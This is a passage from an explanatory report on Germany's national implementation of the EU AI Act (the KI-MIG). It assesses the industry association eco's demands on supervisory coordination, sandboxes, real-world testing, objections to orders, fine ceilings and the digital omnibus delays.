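The governing groups' amendments strengthened the exchange between authorities but gave no one the power to make a final decision. The most important amendment for eco's complaint concerns the Federal-State Committee on AI, which brings together the federal and state market surveillance authorities and the future cybersecurity authority. According to the explanation in the committee report, its members are to hold a non-binding exchange, particularly about concrete test cases. The Federal-State Committee will also join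 the German Market Surveillance Forum, an existing body for general product inspection. The SPD said the idea responded to problems identified when authorities and companies tried out the planned procedures.

eco acknowledged the new committee but objected that it still did not amount to binding cooperation. The wording of the act supports this, since the centre "can" set the committee up, although the explanation assumes that it will. Notifying authorities are not among the members. The centre could create a separate committee for them, which would come close to the forum eco had requested.

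The fifth task on the centre's list, training and test recommendations, also dates from June. The Bundestag committee wanted the centre to be more active and offer help on its own initiative. The recommendations are expressly non-binding, but they could still have considerable influence, especially on small inspectorates without their own AI specialists. eco's June statement did not comment on this task, although it called for consistent guidance on interpretation.

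eco did welcome the evaluation clause. The government had originally planned a single review within three years, which BDI considered too late. The clause passed by the Bundestag (2026) requires two, the first within 18 months of the act's entry into force, so by 29 January 2028, and the second by 29 July 2029. Both must examine how the authorities work together. The later review must also take account of the authorities' resources and the views of companies, consumer organisations and other affected groups. The government has to report the results to the Bundestag each time.

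eco sees the reviews as a chance to strengthen the centre and to examine whether business, academia, civil society and the Länder need a more binding role. However, the clause does not oblige the government to propose changes, and the government would be assessing a structure it designed itself. Even a highly critical report would not remove the ban on mixed administration.

The Bundestag (2026) offered regular talks instead of an advisory board. In the resolution it adopted with the act, it announced that its digital committee would discuss the AI Act every six months with representatives of public authorities, business, civil society and research. eco welcomed this as a way to spot problems early. The talks let outsiders be heard in parliament, but don't give them a seat at the centre or a right to information from the authorities. They are also based on a resolution, so a future committee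 could drop them without a change in the law.

### Whether the arrangements are in place

It is unclear whether the Federal-State Committee has met and which Länder have named authorities to supervise AI in their own public bodies. The act sets no date for a first meeting. It also gives the Länder no transition period, although the Bundesrat asked for twelve months so that they could recruit staff, provide funding and pass any Land legislation they needed. The Bundesregierung refused because the Bundesnetzagentur would have had to supervise Länder bodies in the meantime, which the government considered constitutionally doubtful even for a year.

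Hessen warned during the consultation that it was still unclear how the Bundesnetzagentur and the Länder authorities could cooperate effectively. The Bundestag added a duty for the Bundesnetzagentur to publish the authorities' responsibilities and contact details on its website, much as BVDW had requested, so companies should at least be able to find out whom to contact. However, the Bundesnetzagentur cannot publish an authority's details until the Land has named it.

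## Sandboxes, fines and the burden on companies

eco called for "unbureaucratic" implementation from the start, and it meant several things by this. In May 2024 eco asked for 1:1 implementation, under which Germany adds no duties to those in the AI Act. The opposite, gold-plating, means using an EU law as an occasion to set stricter national rules. eco also wanted early guidance with practical examples, simpler reporting for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and free access to regulatory sandboxes. eco's *Germany is still in the starting blocks in the AI race* (2025) demanded support for SMEs instead of a "bureaucratic jungle", and the October statement added that the Bundesnetzagentur needed enough staff and money to provide it.

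eco got 1:1 implementation. The National Regulatory Control Council, which checks the costs of federal bills, found no sign that the bill went beyond EU law. Its opinion is attached to the Bundesregierung's bill. But this achieves less than it may seem. Most of a company's work comes from the AI Act itself, for example risk management and technical documentation, and 1:1 implementation leaves all of that in place. eco also applied the principle only to duties. Some of the relief it requested, such as binding recognition of sandbox reports, would have gone beyond the AI Act.

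eco's survey, in which 41% of IT decision-makers named the unclear legal situation as the biggest hurdle to using AI, does little to show which kind of relief companies need. eco gave neither the number of respondents nor the name of a polling firm. Even in a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error would be about three points, so the one-point lead over security concerns means little. Nor can the survey show whether lighter supervision would have made companies more confident.

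### Guidance and the staff to give it

The Bundesnetzagentur already runs an AI Service Desk, which eco welcomed and wanted expanded. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the desk offers an online tool for a first estimate of a system's risk level, information on European guidelines and help with training staff. Section 12 of the KI-MIG, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, makes providing general information of this kind a legal task, with particular attention to SMEs and start-ups.

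Under section 12, a public body can ask the Bundesnetzagentur for advice on whether a particular program counts as an AI system, or as a high-risk one, once its ministry has signed an agreement to cover the cost. The section gives companies no equivalent right, although eco argued in 2024 that developers must be able to tell reliably whether their system is high-risk. The Bundesnetzagentur has to publish the main reasons for its advice to public bodies, so a company with a similar borderline case may benefit.

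The government planned 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur, 33.2 of them for specialist work. The Bundesregierung put the annual costs as follows:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Specialist staff | €3.7 million |
| Materials and equipment for them | €1.1 million |
| Overheads | €1.4 million |
| Running costs, including IT and the sandbox | €6.3 million |
| Set-up costs, 2026 to 2028 only | €1.0 million |
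| Total until 2028 | €13.5 million |

The specialists have to cover inspections, complaints, the coordination centre and the sandbox. The government expects them to have broad knowledge but lack expertise in particular areas of AI, so the budget also pays for outside experts. The control council considered the staffing estimates especially uncertain and wanted the Federal Statistical Office to check the costs soon. In its resolution of June 2026, the Bundestag told the government to regularly review how efficient and practical the Bundesnetzagentur's advice is, using performance figures that the agency is to develop. The reviews may reveal a shortage of staff, but the resolution provides no extra money for hiring.

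### How a sandbox works

Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act set the framework for sandboxes, and section 13 of the KI-MIG requires the Bundesnetzagentur to run at least one. Suppose the software supplier from the earlier example is developing a new program that ranks job applicants by their written answers. It would go through four stages:

1. **Application.** The supplier applies to the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's detailed rules must ensure that any provider meeting the criteria can apply and receives a decision within three months.
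2. **Plan.** The supplier and the Bundesnetzagentur agree in writing what the supplier will develop or test, under which conditions and for how long.
3. **Development and testing.** Officials explain what the AI Act requires and help to find risks, for example that the program ranks older applicants lower. The data protection authority takes part if the project involves personal data. If a serious risk appears that the supplier cannot reduce, the officials can stop the test.
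4. **Exit.** The Bundesnetzagentur writes an exit report on the activities, the results and the lessons learned. The supplier can also ask for written proof of what it completed successfully.

The supplier still has to complete a conformity assessment before it sells the program. This is the check that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements. For hiring software, the supplier does this assessment itself.

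The German sandbox will probably be modest at first. The government's cost estimate assumes that participants receive regulatory guidance but no computing infrastructure or data. It is also undecided whether the sandbox will include tests under real conditions. The government intends to revise the estimate after a first phase lasting until 2030. In February 2026 eco suggested linking the sandbox with the EU's AI Factories and Data Labs, which could give small companies the computing power and data that the sandbox itself lacks.

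### Which sandbox demands the law meets

eco's demands come from its papers of May 2024 and October 2025. The AI Act already satisfied several of them, so Germany had little to add.

| eco's demand | What the AI Act provides | What the KI-MIG adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and simple access for all developers | Free for SMEs, apart from exceptional costs; simple procedures | The digital ministry can settle fees and procedures by ordinance | Largely met for SMEs, open for larger firms |
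| Priority for SMEs without excluding larger firms | Priority for SMEs; others may apply | Priority also for universities, research institutions and their spin-offs | Met, if there are enough places |
| Uniform test conditions | Common rules from the Commission | A duty to cooperate with other authorities that run sandboxes | Depends on the detailed rules |
| No penalties for breaches during testing | No fines for participants who keep to the plan and follow guidance in good faith | Nothing | Met, with conditions |
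| Binding recognition of exit reports | Authorities and testing organisations must take the reports "positively into account" | Nothing | Not met |

The KI-MIG's main addition is the extra priority for research, which applies only where a project brings applied research to market more easily or quickly. SMEs will still have to share the sandbox places with these projects. In February, eco asked for enough capacity to give SMEs and start-ups realistic access. The KI-MIG sets no minimum number of places and no date for the ministry's ordinance, which eco wanted as soon as possible.

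eco hoped the sandbox would be a "risk-free" space for innovation, and here the AI Act stops short. It waives fines, but participants remain liable for damage they cause to others. If the hiring program wrongly rejected real applicants during a test, they could still seek compensation under the ordinary rules. The waiver extends to data protection fines only if the data protection authority took part in the supervision and gave guidance. Removing liability as well would have shifted the cost of failed experiments to the people affected by them.

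In 2024 eco also wrote, incorrectly, that Article 57(7) creates a presumption of conformity for companies that successfully complete a sandbox test. The AI Act creates such a presumption elsewhere. For instance, a system that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Under Article 57(7), companies may use the sandbox exit report as evidence. Authorities and testing organisations must take the report positively into account to speed up their checks to a reasonable extent, but they can still conclude that the system breaks the rules.

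By October 2025 eco described the legal position more accurately. It called the reports possible evidence of conformity and asked that authorities and testing organisations be required to accept them, which would have been unnecessary if a presumption of conformity already existed. eco expected binding recognition to reduce administrative work and make it easier to enter the market, especially for SMEs. However, an exit report describes a system at one stage of development, and the supplier may retrain the system the following month. The Bundestag also could not have bound authorities in other member states, where a German supplier may want to sell. eco recognised the cross-border problem and suggested harmonising the reports across the EU in the long run.

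Requiring testing organisations to recognise the report would make no difference for the hiring program, since its supplier carries out the assessment. The report would matter mainly if the Bundesnetzagentur later inspected the program. The maker of the diagnostic software would gain more because that software needs an outside assessment.

### Testing outside a sandbox

A company can also test a high-risk system under real conditions without joining a sandbox. Under section 14 of the KI-MIG, it submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority responsible for the system. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, its approval counts as given. The government's bill applied the section only to Annex III systems, such as hiring software, but the Bundestag extended it to AI in products such as medical devices.

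Whether silence counts as approval was one of the few points on which Germany had a real choice, because the AI Act leaves it to national law. In its October statement, eco asked only that the plans not be too complex, especially for SMEs, and did not mention the 30 days. The Commission decides what a plan must contain, so Germany could do little to simplify them.

Deemed approval protects companies from slow authorities, but an understaffed authority could let a test begin without having read the plan. In any case, participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, the company must be able to reverse the system's decisions, and a test may last up to six months and be extended once for the same length. The rule may also help companies less than they expect, because the act refers to "no answer", so an authority could probably prevent automatic approval by replying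 with a question.

### Whether an objection stops an official order

eco feared that a small company might have to suspend its business while it disputed an order. It therefore asked for section 11 to state that objections suspend official decisions wherever EU law allows this.

Under German administrative law, objecting to an order normally suspends it until the dispute is over. If the Bundesnetzagentur orders a supplier to withdraw its hiring software, for example, a supplier that objects does not normally have to comply in the meantime. Section 11 lists only the exceptions. Objections and lawsuits do not suspend orders about AI in medical devices or radio equipment, or any AI Act order from BaFin. The government wanted the same procedure for the AI as for the product or bank concerned, and it argued that public trust in financial markets depends on quick action.

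An objection would therefore normally suspend an order about the supplier's hiring or grading software, but not one about its diagnostic software or a bank's credit scoring. Even for the hiring and grading software, the authority can order immediate enforcement if it gives reasons, and the supplier would then have to ask a court for temporary protection. eco thus got most of what it wanted through existing law, though the protection is weakest where an authority sees an urgent danger. That limit is reasonable, because a general right to suspend orders would let a company keep using a harmful system until the court case ended.

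### How high the fines can be

The AI Act caps fines for the most important breaches. Under Article 99(4), breaches of most duties for high-risk systems and of the transparency duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and, under Article 99(6), the lower one to SMEs. Broadly, an SME has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million.

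For an SME with a turnover of €10 million, 3% is €300,000. This is less than €15 million, so €300,000 is the ceiling. For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, 3% is €60 million, which is more than €15 million and therefore the ceiling. The same method gives the maximum for the other two categories:

| Breach | Statutory figures | SME, €10 million turnover | Large firm, €2 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
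| Banned practices | €35 million or 7% | €700,000 | €140 million |
| Most high-risk and transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | €300,000 | €60 million |
| Misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €100,000 | €20 million |

eco argued that fines must be noticeable but should not deter investment, above all by SMEs, and it warned of penalties that could threaten a company's existence. For the SME in the table, €300,000 would be painful. If the company earned a profit of 5%, the maximum fine would consume more than half a year's profit. It would rarely ruin an otherwise healthy business, and authorities must take a company's size and the seriousness of the breach into account before they come near the maximum. A young company with little revenue would face an even lower ceiling. An order to withdraw its only product would probably be the greater danger.

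The maximum fine is highest relative to turnover for companies just too large for the SME rule. A firm with 1,000 employees and a turnover of €200 million could be fined €15 million, which is 7.5% of its turnover. eco focused on SMEs and did not raise this problem in its October statement.

Section 15 of the KI-MIG adds national fines of up to €50,000 for breaches that Article 99 leaves to member states. These breaches include refusing an authority access to a system's logs, failing to assess the effects on fundamental rights where the AI Act requires it, and failing to give people an explanation they are entitled to. The limit does not depend on turnover, so a start-up with a turnover of €500,000 could pay up to €50,000 for deliberately withholding documents, but at most €15,000 for breaking most high-risk duties. For negligence, the general law on administrative offences halves the maximum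 to €25,000, which is still more than the maximum for the apparently more serious breach. If eco wanted to reduce the risk for very small firms, this limit would have been a more precise target than the sanctions framework in general.

### Warnings before fines

eco proposed that authorities respond to minor or first-time breaches mainly with warnings or advice, particularly in the early phase. Companies could then learn from their mistakes and adapt their procedures. The KI-MIG contains no such rule, but it does not rule out the approach either. The AI Act counts warnings among the possible enforcement measures, and German authorities generally have discretion over whether to pursue an administrative offence. An authority that wants to follow eco's advice can do so, although a company has no right to a warning first.

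Consumer and civil society organisations approached enforcement from the perspective of consumers and the public. The consumer association vzbv called for AI supervision to take consumers into account in the title of its statement for the Bundestag hearing, *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!* (2026). AlgorithmWatch's proposed advisory council would have had access to sandbox exit reports, which are published only if both the company and the authority agree.

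There are also strong objections to a general rule of warnings first. A first breach can be serious. A single hiring program may have rejected thousands of applicants before anyone notices the fault, and a warning would not help them. If companies knew that a first breach would bring only a warning, some might wait for an inspection before spending money on compliance, which would put competitors that had complied from the beginning at a disadvantage. eco's proposal is more convincing for minor breaches, such as an incomplete document that a company corrects at once. For serious first breaches, an authority should be able to impose a fine immediately, as the KI-MIG allows. Section 17 exempts public bodies from fines altogether.

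### What the digital omnibus postponed

While the EU was still negotiating the digital omnibus, BVDW and eco complained in a joint letter that it had so far brought neither noticeable simplification nor more legal clarity. The omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems, which include hiring software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also moved the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 into 2027.

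These delays give companies much of the early leniency eco had asked for. The duties for high-risk AI do not yet apply, so no authority can fine a supplier for breaking them. However, the bans on certain practices and most of the transparency duties already apply.

The postponement also spared Germany from missing another deadline. When the KI-MIG took effect on 29 July 2026, the Bundesnetzagentur was still setting up its sandbox and gave no opening date. It is unclear whether the sandbox has opened since. The later it opens, the less time companies will have to use it before the Annex III rules apply in December 2027. Because of the new dates, the first review of the KI-MIG, due by 29 January 2028, can draw on almost no experience with high-risk inspections or fines. The Annex III rules will have applied for less than two months by then.
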